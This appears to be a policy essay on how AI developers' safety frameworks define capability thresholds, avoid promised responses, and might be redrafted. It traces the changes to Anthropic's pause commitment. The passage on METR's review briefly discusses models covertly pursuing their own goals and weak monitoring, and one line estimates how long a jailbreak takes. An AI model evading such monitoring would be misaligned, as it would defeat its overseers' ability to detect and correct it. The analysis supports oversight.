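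A slow trial can still be useful if it finds danger. If an old model gives novices substantial help, a stronger successor very probably does too, unless its safeguards prevent it. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence about the successor, which may be able to do what the old model couldn't. A developer's commitment could therefore apply a finding of danger to every stronger successor and let a finding of safety expire with the next model.

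Anthropic had a different problem with its threshold for *novel* weapons, which until May 2026 applied to models that could "significantly help" fairly well-resourced teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already did so if the words were read literally. It said that such a reading missed the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text.

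The version it adopted that May is much more specific. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team using it no longer needs to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. Footnotes define "few" as hundreds and "well-resourced" as having something like millions of dollars and recent PhDs. They also set the baseline for comparison as a world that has only the best models of 2023.

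This wording is better because it specifies who gets the help, what they can do with it, and what that is compared with. But outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a developer raises a threshold that its models had, read literally, already crossed. A developer can avoid this by testing its wording on existing models before adopting it. The definition is wrong if last year's model already meets it and nobody is worried about that model.

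### When AI progress counts as doubled

It is even harder to show that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because the threshold depends on how fast the technology would have advanced without AI's help. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling its rate.

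Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, a single year brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

This threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year to make up the rest. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, so AI would have to triple the pace of researchers' part of the work. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

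Anthropic revised the definition twice within months. It described its April 2026 changes as mostly clarifications, but some were substantive and brought the definition closer to what Anthropic had meant. The resulting definition compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research.

Under the April text, this part of the condition could be met without progress speeding up. Suppose progress used to run at 100 points a year and would by now have slowed to 50 without AI, because the easy discoveries are gone, but AI brings it back to 100. Progress is then twice what it would have been, so this part is met. In July Anthropic decided that such a case shouldn't count. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, which in this example means 200 points a year.

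Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible. It wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI ever faster, rather than steady progress. But the change made the threshold harder to cross while Anthropic's models were getting close to it. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR then spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. But METR's best guess was right at the threshold, and its range for the speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3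 times, so the evidence could neither establish nor rule out a doubling.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a simpler test that all three companies could share, based on whether progress has been at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They took the figure of five from OpenAI's wording. Three months at five times the trend speed would put a developer twelve months ahead of trend, as would a year at the double speed in Anthropic's definition.

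The measure of progress is an index that combines many benchmarks. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

An outsider can repeat this calculation, which is an advantage, but it detects a speedup only after the fact. By then, a developer may already have made more than a year's progress in three months. A developer could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. And because the measure doesn't establish why progress sped up, a large purchase of computing power could trigger it. The choice of index also matters. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας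 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Acting on proof or acting on doubt

Since so many results are inconclusive, a commitment has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer could act only when evidence shows that it has, or whenever the developer can't rule that out.

Suppose that developers test 100 models, 20 of which are really over the threshold, with these results:

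| Test result | Models really over | Models really under |
|---|---|---|
| Shows crossing | 8 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 38 |
| Rules out crossing | 1 | 40 |

Developers that wait for proof act on 10 models, missing 12 dangerous ones and raising 2 false alarms. Developers that act on doubt act on 59 models, missing 1 dangerous one and raising 40 false alarms. Acting on doubt therefore catches 11 more dangerous models but raises 38 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true when the response is extra security or filters, but much less clear when it is a long halt.

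Developers have mostly acted on doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold when the response was manageable. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cyber security. In August 2026 it acted on doubt again, this time at the more demanding "Critical" level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Within a month it had concluded that the model, Astra, met that threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). A model reaches one of Google's lower thresholds when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

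The choice of rule also affects how hard developers try to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that must act only on proof has little reason to pay for a better test, because the test might provide that proof. If it must act on doubt, a better test could free it from an expensive response, but it will also be tempted to pick tests that clear its models. This is another reason to let an outside evaluator choose the tests.

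Requiring developers to act on doubt creates a problem when a shock hits them all at once. Developers with similar models will probably become unsure whether they have crossed the threshold at the same time, so they will have to respond before anyone can show customers or governments proof of danger. If the required response is a halt, each developer's decision may depend on what it expects the others to do, as in the five-developer model, and each can reasonably argue that its own model is probably fine.

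A commitment can combine the two rules by requiring security and filters when a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a halt only when the crossing is proven. It then needs a deadline for resolving the doubt, or the developer could avoid a halt indefinitely by leaving the question open.

### Who makes the finding

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve the decision, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its internal Safety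 Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

All of these people work for the developer or have a duty to it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, are the best evidence so far on what outsiders can add.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The argument was a chain of claims, one of which was that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, so the reviewers could identify which ones they doubted. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They thought the report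 fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders can check whether a conclusion follows from the published evidence and whether that evidence is slanted in the company's favor. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They couldn't tell whether the report left out anything important or whether Anthropic's tests had drawn out the models' full abilities. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers still have to rely partly on Anthropic's restraint as well as on METR's independence. The reviewers expected better terms in future, since Anthropic had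 engaged them before it announced wider access for evaluators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came two weeks later and drew on far more private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider with deep access could therefore challenge the finding itself. But other readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

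Despite having deep access, METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, which was too late to be of much use in deciding how to handle those models in July. The laboratory trials in biology have the same weakness. Outside review also gives METR no power to make Anthropic do anything.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic has significantly redacted its report and has itself concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The Trust must approve the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and is asked to finish within 30 days. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require a review that could catch the mistake. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review anyway, which helps if it suspects a mistake.

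It would be safer to require the outside review by a set date, or whenever a model comes within a stated distance of the threshold on a test the evaluator runs. The less burdensome safeguards could stay on by default until the evaluator reports.

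## Exceptions, discretion and amendment: how a response is avoided and how to draft against it

Even if a threshold is clear and an outside evaluator honestly reports that a model has crossed it, a commitment achieves little if the developer's response is optional. If the framework says that the developer "may consider" a pause, the developer can consider one briefly and then carry on. Lawyers who write commercial contracts have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their methods would suit a safety framework.

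### Five ways out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes 2025 framework wording that lets developers avoid a promised response in at least five ways. Some of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Exit | Wording | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verb | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Decide not to |
| Safeguards left for later | Google DeepMind is "actively researching approaches" to models that might evade human control | Decide, when the time comes, that whatever it has is enough |
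| Milder response | Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Add a filter where it might have withdrawn the model |
| Control over timing | Anthropic will review its safeguards "on a reasonable cadence" | Put off the review until after a busy period |
| Amendment | Google DeepMind compared AI progress with "2020–2024 rates", then with "historical rates" | Loosen the standard before a model reaches it |

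Most of the twelve frameworks in the study use discretionary language about pausing. Leaving safeguards to be defined later is easier to defend than discretion over pausing, because nobody knows exactly how to contain abilities that no model has yet. But the delay can be long. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic's earlier policies reserved a set of "ASL-4" standards for more dangerous models and never clearly defined them.

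Testing schedules get less attention than they should, since a company without one can release a model first and test it thoroughly later. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on how often they promise to test their models. Anthropic did best, with a schedule based on both time and computing power, and the Korean company Naver promised a test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

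A developer that can't use one of these exits may use another. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued that a very costly response gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. A developer that makes its response stricter but keeps control of the tests will probably test later and interpret the results more generously.

An amendment can also introduce another way to avoid a response. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that committed it to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but the August version says "we may notify". The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, scored above them on cyber tests, and the August version dropped them. xAI didn't break a promise, because it had adopted only a draft, but anyone who had relied on that draft would have expected a response.

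### How the pause clauses scored

The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Its researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8.

One criterion was whether the company must stop if it can't put adequate safeguards in place. No framework scored above 50 percent on this, and eight of the twelve scored 25 or less. The four that reached 50 all had gaps:

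- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest threshold but didn't say whether it would withdraw models already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, with weaker wording for models it had already released.
- Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a similar model from another company could cancel the promise.
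- xAI said that it might shut a system down if the risk was "material and unjustifiable".

The score for xAI looks generous, because saying that a company "may" do something doesn't commit it to doing it. So METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development is less reassuring than it sounds.

The study has limits. It covers only what companies wrote, and a company with vague documents may still behave well. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers deliberately scored "we may" lower than "we will", so their scores can't show whether a developer is ever right to keep some discretion.

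### Who bears a shock that hits everyone

Company takeovers raise a similar problem. The buyer and seller often wait months between signing an agreement and completing it, and the business may get much worse in the meantime. The agreement therefore lets the buyer walk away if the business suffers a *material adverse effect*, and the seller's lawyers try to narrow that right.

Contracts to buy a company usually don't let the buyer back out because of events that affect a whole market or industry, such as recessions, wars and changes in the law. Most do let the buyer count such an event as grounds for backing out to the extent that it hurts the company disproportionately. If a recession cuts revenue by 30 percent across an industry and by 50 percent at the company for sale, the buyer can count only the extra 20 points. This provision appeared in none of the surveyed deals from 1993 and 1995,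 17 percent of those from 2000, and 87 percent of those from 2019.

Lawyers and economists offer two explanations for this division of risk. The seller can't control a recession, and the buyer would have faced it whatever it had bought. But the seller can prevent many of the problems inside its own business, and more cheaply than the buyer could.

The pandemic tested such a contract in Delaware, where many American companies settle their disputes. In September 2019 a subsidiary of the Chinese insurer Anbang agreed to sell a company with fifteen luxury hotels to the Korean financial group Mirae for $5.8 billion. The parties were due to complete the sale on 17 April 2020, when hardly anyone was staying in hotels, but Mirae refused.

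The contract's list of excluded events included "natural disasters or calamities" but didn't mention pandemics. Mirae argued that "calamities" meant sudden events that damage property, such as the collapse of a building. Laster (2020), the judge in *AB Stable VIII LLC v. MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC*, held that the pandemic was a calamity in the ordinary sense of the word. Unusually, the contract had no provision for disproportionate effects, so Mirae couldn't use the exit even if these hotels had suffered more than others.

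It won the case anyway. The seller had also promised to run the hotels "only in the ordinary course of business", consistent with past practice. That promise had no exception for calamities, and the seller had made extensive changes to the hotels' operations because of the pandemic. Laster ruled that it had broken the promise and that Mirae could therefore terminate. (Mirae had another ground for refusing to complete the sale, because a fraudster had filed fake deeds to some of the hotels and insurers wouldn't fully cover the consequences.)

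The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in December 2021, holding that the seller had to run the business in line with its "operational history" (Hogan Lovells, *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels*). The court accepted that the seller's steps were reasonable and that others in the industry had taken similar ones, but this didn't excuse the breach (Cleary Gottlieb, *The Delaware Supreme Court Speaks on ‘Ordinary Course’ Covenants*, 2021). The seller had argued on appeal that this reading of the promise was inconsistent with the clause on material adverse effects (*Busted Deals*, 2021).

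In a takeover, the buyer normally can't use a market-wide shock as an excuse to back out. Safety frameworks tend to do the opposite, since a developer's escape clause is more likely to release it when the rest of the industry has also stopped complying. A developer could adopt the takeover rule and promise that a shock to the whole industry won't suspend its response, though a shock that hurts it far more than its rivals might. The cost argument also supports this, because a developer can prepare for a halt much more cheaply than the public can prepare for a dangerous model.

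The hotel case also suggests drafting exceptions carefully. A broad word such as "calamities" will cover shocks that nobody had in mind, and probably even more if the developer interprets its own clause. An exception to one promise doesn't automatically apply to another. Suppose a developer may suspend a halt in an emergency but has promised, without exceptions, to test its models every three months. If it stops testing in that emergency, it breaks the testing promise, even if the decision is sensible and all its rivals do the same.

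When companies negotiate a takeover contract, each side's lawyers try to remove terms that would let the other side back out. A developer writes its framework alone, so nobody challenges the exceptions before it publishes them.

### Why keep an exit at all

The best argument for allowing exits, despite the trouble they cause, comes from *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001). In its model, two countries promise each other low trade barriers. From time to time, one government comes under intense pressure to protect an industry, and neither country can predict when. That government can resist, abandon the agreement, or use an escape clause. If it uses the clause, it publicly accepts a penalty, raises its barriers for one period and then returns to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

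The penalty for using the clause has to be high enough that governments don't use it all the time, but no higher than the value they place on the agreement's future. Suppose an AI developer values the survival of a shared safety agreement at 8. Ignoring the agreement for a year would gain the developer 1 in an ordinary year, 5 in a hard year and 12 in a severe one.

| Penalty for a one-year exit | Ordinary year | Hard year | Severe year |
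|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exit | Exit | Exit |
| 3 | Keep | Exit | Exit |
| 6 | Keep | Keep | Exit |
| 10 | Keep | Keep | Abandon the agreement |

With a penalty of 6, the developer accepts the penalty in a severe year and then returns to the agreement. With a penalty of 10, it would rather lose the agreement, which is worth only 8. If one year in twenty is severe, the agreement with the higher penalty has about a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. Lohmann's override, which also carries a penalty, was meant to produce better policy in a crisis, whereas the main benefit here is that the agreement survives the crisis.

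Rosendorff and Milner find some support for this in the history of trade. Between 1950 and 1994, governments used the main escape clause in the world trade rules only 150 times. The clause required strong proof of injury, and exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Since 1970, governments have used the less demanding antidumping procedure, which is meant for imports sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times. The two procedures cover different complaints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the escape clause's stricter conditions. But trade officials evidently saw the same problem. In the negotiations that set up the World Trade Organization, governments banned one common way of avoiding the escape clause and made the clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

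A developer should expect the same thing to happen in its framework. It won't accept a penalty for openly suspending a halt if it can delay the test without one, so a suspension clause with a penalty is only useful once the penalty-free ways to avoid a halt are closed.

The model is weaker when a shock hits everyone, because Rosendorff and Milner assume that each country's shocks are independent. They write in a footnote that correlated shocks wouldn't change their central result, but they don't model them. If five AI developers all suspend their promises in the same month, each has good reason to doubt that the others will come back. The agreement might then be worth 5 to each of them instead of 8. A penalty of 6 would exceed that value, so in a severe year they would all abandon the agreement. A penalty of 4 would save it, but developers would then also use the exit in hard years.

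The other weakness is that some of a developer's exits are permanent, whereas a government can always lower a tariff again. A temporary exit makes sense for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can switch off. Published weights can't be recalled, so a framework should exclude publishing them from any escape clause.

Williams and Freund also argue that companies should be candid about exits, because being honest about their constraints is better than maintaining a commitment they won't follow. But they see a danger in escape clauses that depend on an argument. If a developer may carry on whenever doing so adds little risk, it has an incentive to say the added risk is small even if it isn't. A fixed penalty reduces this problem because it applies however good the developer's argument is.

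### A weak clause, redrafted

xAI's clause from 2025 is a useful one to practise on. If the risk from a system was "material and unjustifiable", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". An outsider couldn't tell from this when a shutdown was due or how long it would last. The version below applies to cyber attack and uses the simulated company network described earlier. The time limits and the sum of money are only illustrations.

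1. *"An outside evaluator will run the network test within 14 days after training ends, and every six months after that. A model that captures the network at least once in 60 attempts is over the threshold."* This replaces "material and unjustifiable" with a dated test. In exchange, the developer gives up the freedom to wait for a better test, and it may have to keep using this one after it has become outdated.

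2. *"Until the evaluator clears a new model, the developer will keep it under its strictest security and will not release it."* The response now applies unless someone lifts it. The cost is that even a harmless model may have to wait 44 days, if the evaluator uses all the time that the first and fourth clauses allow.

3. *"The evaluator may not have a financial interest in the developer or its rivals. The developer may not dismiss it, or withhold its fee, because of a finding."* This gives the decision to somebody without a stake in the answer. Few people are both qualified and independent, and the developer has to let them work with its most sensitive model. It also has to live with their mistakes.

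4. *"The evaluator will decide within 30 days of each test. If it finds that a released model is over the threshold, or reaches no decision, the developer will shut off access within 48 hours. Access will stay off until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work."* "May" has become "will", with a deadline. The price is that a late report could shut down a perfectly safe product, so the developer would need a plan for customers who depend on it.

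5. *"The developer will announce every finding, shutdown and suspension within three days."* Employees, customers and other developers can then see whether it is keeping its promise. Rivals will also learn how far its research has got, and thieves will learn which model is worth stealing. The developer could reasonably withhold technical details, but not the announcement itself.

6. *"The board may suspend a shutdown for up to 60 days if it would endanger life or essential services. The developer must first forfeit $50 million from a deposit. The board may not suspend another shutdown for six months. Lost revenue or lost ground to rivals is not a reason, even if a shock has hit the whole industry."* This is the costly, temporary and public exit that Rosendorff and Milner recommend. The waiting period resembles a World Trade Organization rule against using an escape clause again straight away,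 which Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, examined for governments that know more than their partners about the pressure they are under. The disadvantage is that a real emergency may last longer than 60 days.

7. *"A change that weakens any of these clauses, including this one, takes effect 180 days after publication. It never applies to a model whose training has already begun."* The developer can still strengthen its promise at once, but it can't quickly repair a bad threshold. Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to keep its flawed definition of help with novel weapons for six more months.

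Suppose the new version applies, training ends on 1 March, and the model captures the network in the test on 15 March. On 20 March a rival releases a similar model, and customers start to leave. The developer publishes a weaker policy the next day, but it takes effect only on 17 September and doesn't cover this model. The board can't use the escape clause either, because no essential service depends on a model that nobody outside the developer has used. The developer has to hold the model back or openly break its promise. Under the original wording, it could have decided that the risk was justifiable and released the model in March without breaking its promise.

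A developer can still break the new version, and if it is only a policy on a website, perhaps nobody can sue. Mirae could go to court because it had a contract. A developer could give a large customer, or the trustee who holds the deposit, the same standing by putting the clauses into a contract with them.

Few developers would accept all seven clauses at once. The second and the seventh are probably the most valuable, because they don't depend on anyone making a brave decision during a crisis. The third is the hardest to do without, because without it the developer could clear its own model on the first day.

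### How far the law closes the exits

Legislators have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 fines large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. It also forbids them to make false or misleading statements about whether they are complying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

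California law still lets a developer weaken its framework. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That should end silent amendments like some of those in 2025, but a weaker promise can take effect before the public hears about it. The law doesn't require anyone else to agree that the reasons are good.

The fine is also small. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest takes in more than $1 million a day. A weeks-long halt would cost far more than the fine. Fining developers for breaking their own promises may also discourage them from making firm ones. A developer can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something, so cautious lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever the law allows.

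New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal rules, but Congress hasn't passed any.

The European Union goes further, because it doesn't leave the content of a framework entirely to the developer. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria for their frameworks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their framework and every update, with a record of what they changed and why. They can revise the framework, but if it no longer meets the code's criteria, they can't use the code to show that they comply. But they define many of their own risk levels, so they have some room to loosen them.

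The law may also apply to a different document from the one people have read. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund mention. SaferAI's researchers graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. A developer could therefore keep its legal framework modest and put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, which it could probably weaken without breaking these laws.

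California and New York could close much of this gap by requiring developers who weaken a framework to publish the new version *before* it takes effect, and to apply the old one to any model already in training. They could also require developers to list every safety commitment they have made elsewhere and state whether each is part of the legal framework.

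## The rise and removal of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, with a promise to stop training new models if safeguards fell behind. It amended the framework three times and withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had ever led to a pause. Every version is public, so outsiders can see what changed and roughly how close Anthropic was to having to pause at the time of each change.

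### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet its safety requirements. It grouped those requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

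Anthropic promised to stop training if a test during training gave a warning before the next level's security was ready. It would then work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't been, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

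Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the idea that its own models could acceptably be dangerous if other companies' models were, because accepting it would encourage a "race to the bottom".

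Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, but it expected most changes to be small. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Readers therefore had good reason to think that the promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

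### Two rounds of amendment

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or give a warning too early. It would instead have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. This was stricter in one respect, since under the wording in force by May 2025 Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. But an outsider could no longer conclude that a pause was due by comparing a score with a published limit, because someone at Anthropic had to judge how good the case was.

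Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also broadened the exception to its promise in that version. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. A careless competitor was now enough to excuse Anthropic, where previously it had taken something like a rogue state. The promise now depended on what rivals did, though many people still treated it as absolute.

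At the same time, Anthropic admitted several lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, which broke a very minor promise, and it then doubled the interval to six months. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The other October changes count as rewriting promises. By Anthropic's own judgment, no model yet needed ASL-3 safeguards, so no pause was due.

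In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That commitment had required Anthropic to plan for the next level while it still seemed remote. Anthropic explained the change by saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It added new thresholds, including one for models that substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it only promised more information later about the ASL-4 safeguards that such models would need.

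Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model about seven weeks after dropping this duty. If it was already developing a model at that level in March, the duty already applied and Anthropic broke it. No public evidence establishes that it was, so it is fairer to call the duty "rewritten" than "broken".

### The safeguards of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single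 employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 safeguards on its new model, Claude Opus 4. They included a filter and limits on outbound traffic to stop anyone copying out the full weights (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The company had started work on the safeguards before any of its models required them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

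The company described the step as precautionary and said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 was definitely over the threshold. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted this statement and wondered whether it meant that Anthropic had technically not broken its original commitment. The distinction doesn't affect the safeguards, which Anthropic applied as its own rule required whenever it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold.

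Anthropic therefore kept its promise on restricting use. Whether it kept its promise on security depends on when it learned that it couldn't clear Opus 4, and that date isn't public. If it knew before 14 May, it owed the older standard, and narrowing that standard was a breach unless a clause allowing temporary measures covered the gap. If it found out afterwards, it rewrote the standard in time. This is possible but harder to believe, because eight days is not long to finish assessing a model and prepare its release.

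The episode is also the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how much work the filters took. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers the filters had blocked by mistake, ruled on exemption requests, and made sure partner companies selling access to the models used the same filters. He believes that without something like the policy, some teams would have made this a priority and others wouldn't, and the filters would have been weak.

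Karnofsky isn't neutral, since he worked on the policy, but he isn't sure that the filters deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights took attention away from more ordinary security. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, estimated that a person could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question.

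### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment and moved the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it wrote that it could not commit to following alone. It also began to publish two new kinds of document:

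- A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security and safety research. Anthropic grades its own progress in public but describes the goals as "not hard commitments".
- A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Williams and Freund describe the main effect as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

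The early results of the roadmap are hard to interpret. On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its goals, but one was an internal report and the other was only to launch some ambitious research projects on security. It then replaced the second goal with more detailed ones. On the same day it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, it had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases its policy didn't cover, though outsiders can't check how seriously it considers a pause.

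Anthropic's promise to pause is best described as "rewritten", because Anthropic amended the policy. "Lawfully suspended" doesn't fit, since Anthropic didn't use the policy's escape clause. "Broken" would fit if one of its models had already reached a threshold that required ASL-4 safeguards, but Anthropic's position was that none had.

That isn't certain, for two reasons. First, on 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold of fully replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold wouldn't have required a pause, though. It called for security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had made the risk from misaligned models acceptable, and Anthropic was already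 publishing sabotage reports that made part of that case. Second, Anthropic later conceded that many models already met its threshold for novel weapons, read literally. Version 3.0 had changed the wording of that threshold, so the concession doesn't prove that a model had crossed the old one.

### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic announced the new policy, it wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. This is true, at least in biology, where its tests had left it in the "zone of ambiguity". But the old policy already required safeguards in cases of doubt, and Anthropic had followed that rule in May 2025. The ambiguity did make it harder to persuade governments and rivals to act, since Anthropic had hoped to point to a crossed threshold and wasn't sure that it had crossed one. That difficulty is a good reason to expect little help from others, but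 a weaker reason for Anthropic to withdraw a promise about its own conduct.

Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring frameworks, and Anthropic counted these among its policy's successes. Karnofsky argues more narrowly, and with good reason, that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. But he also observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this is an argument for companies to make commitments.

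Anthropic's next reason was that no company could reach the higher safeguards alone. To illustrate this, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes RAND's top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But the old policy's minimum was protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had warned that it might need more. Karnofsky thinks even the minimum was out of reach in the time available unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar.

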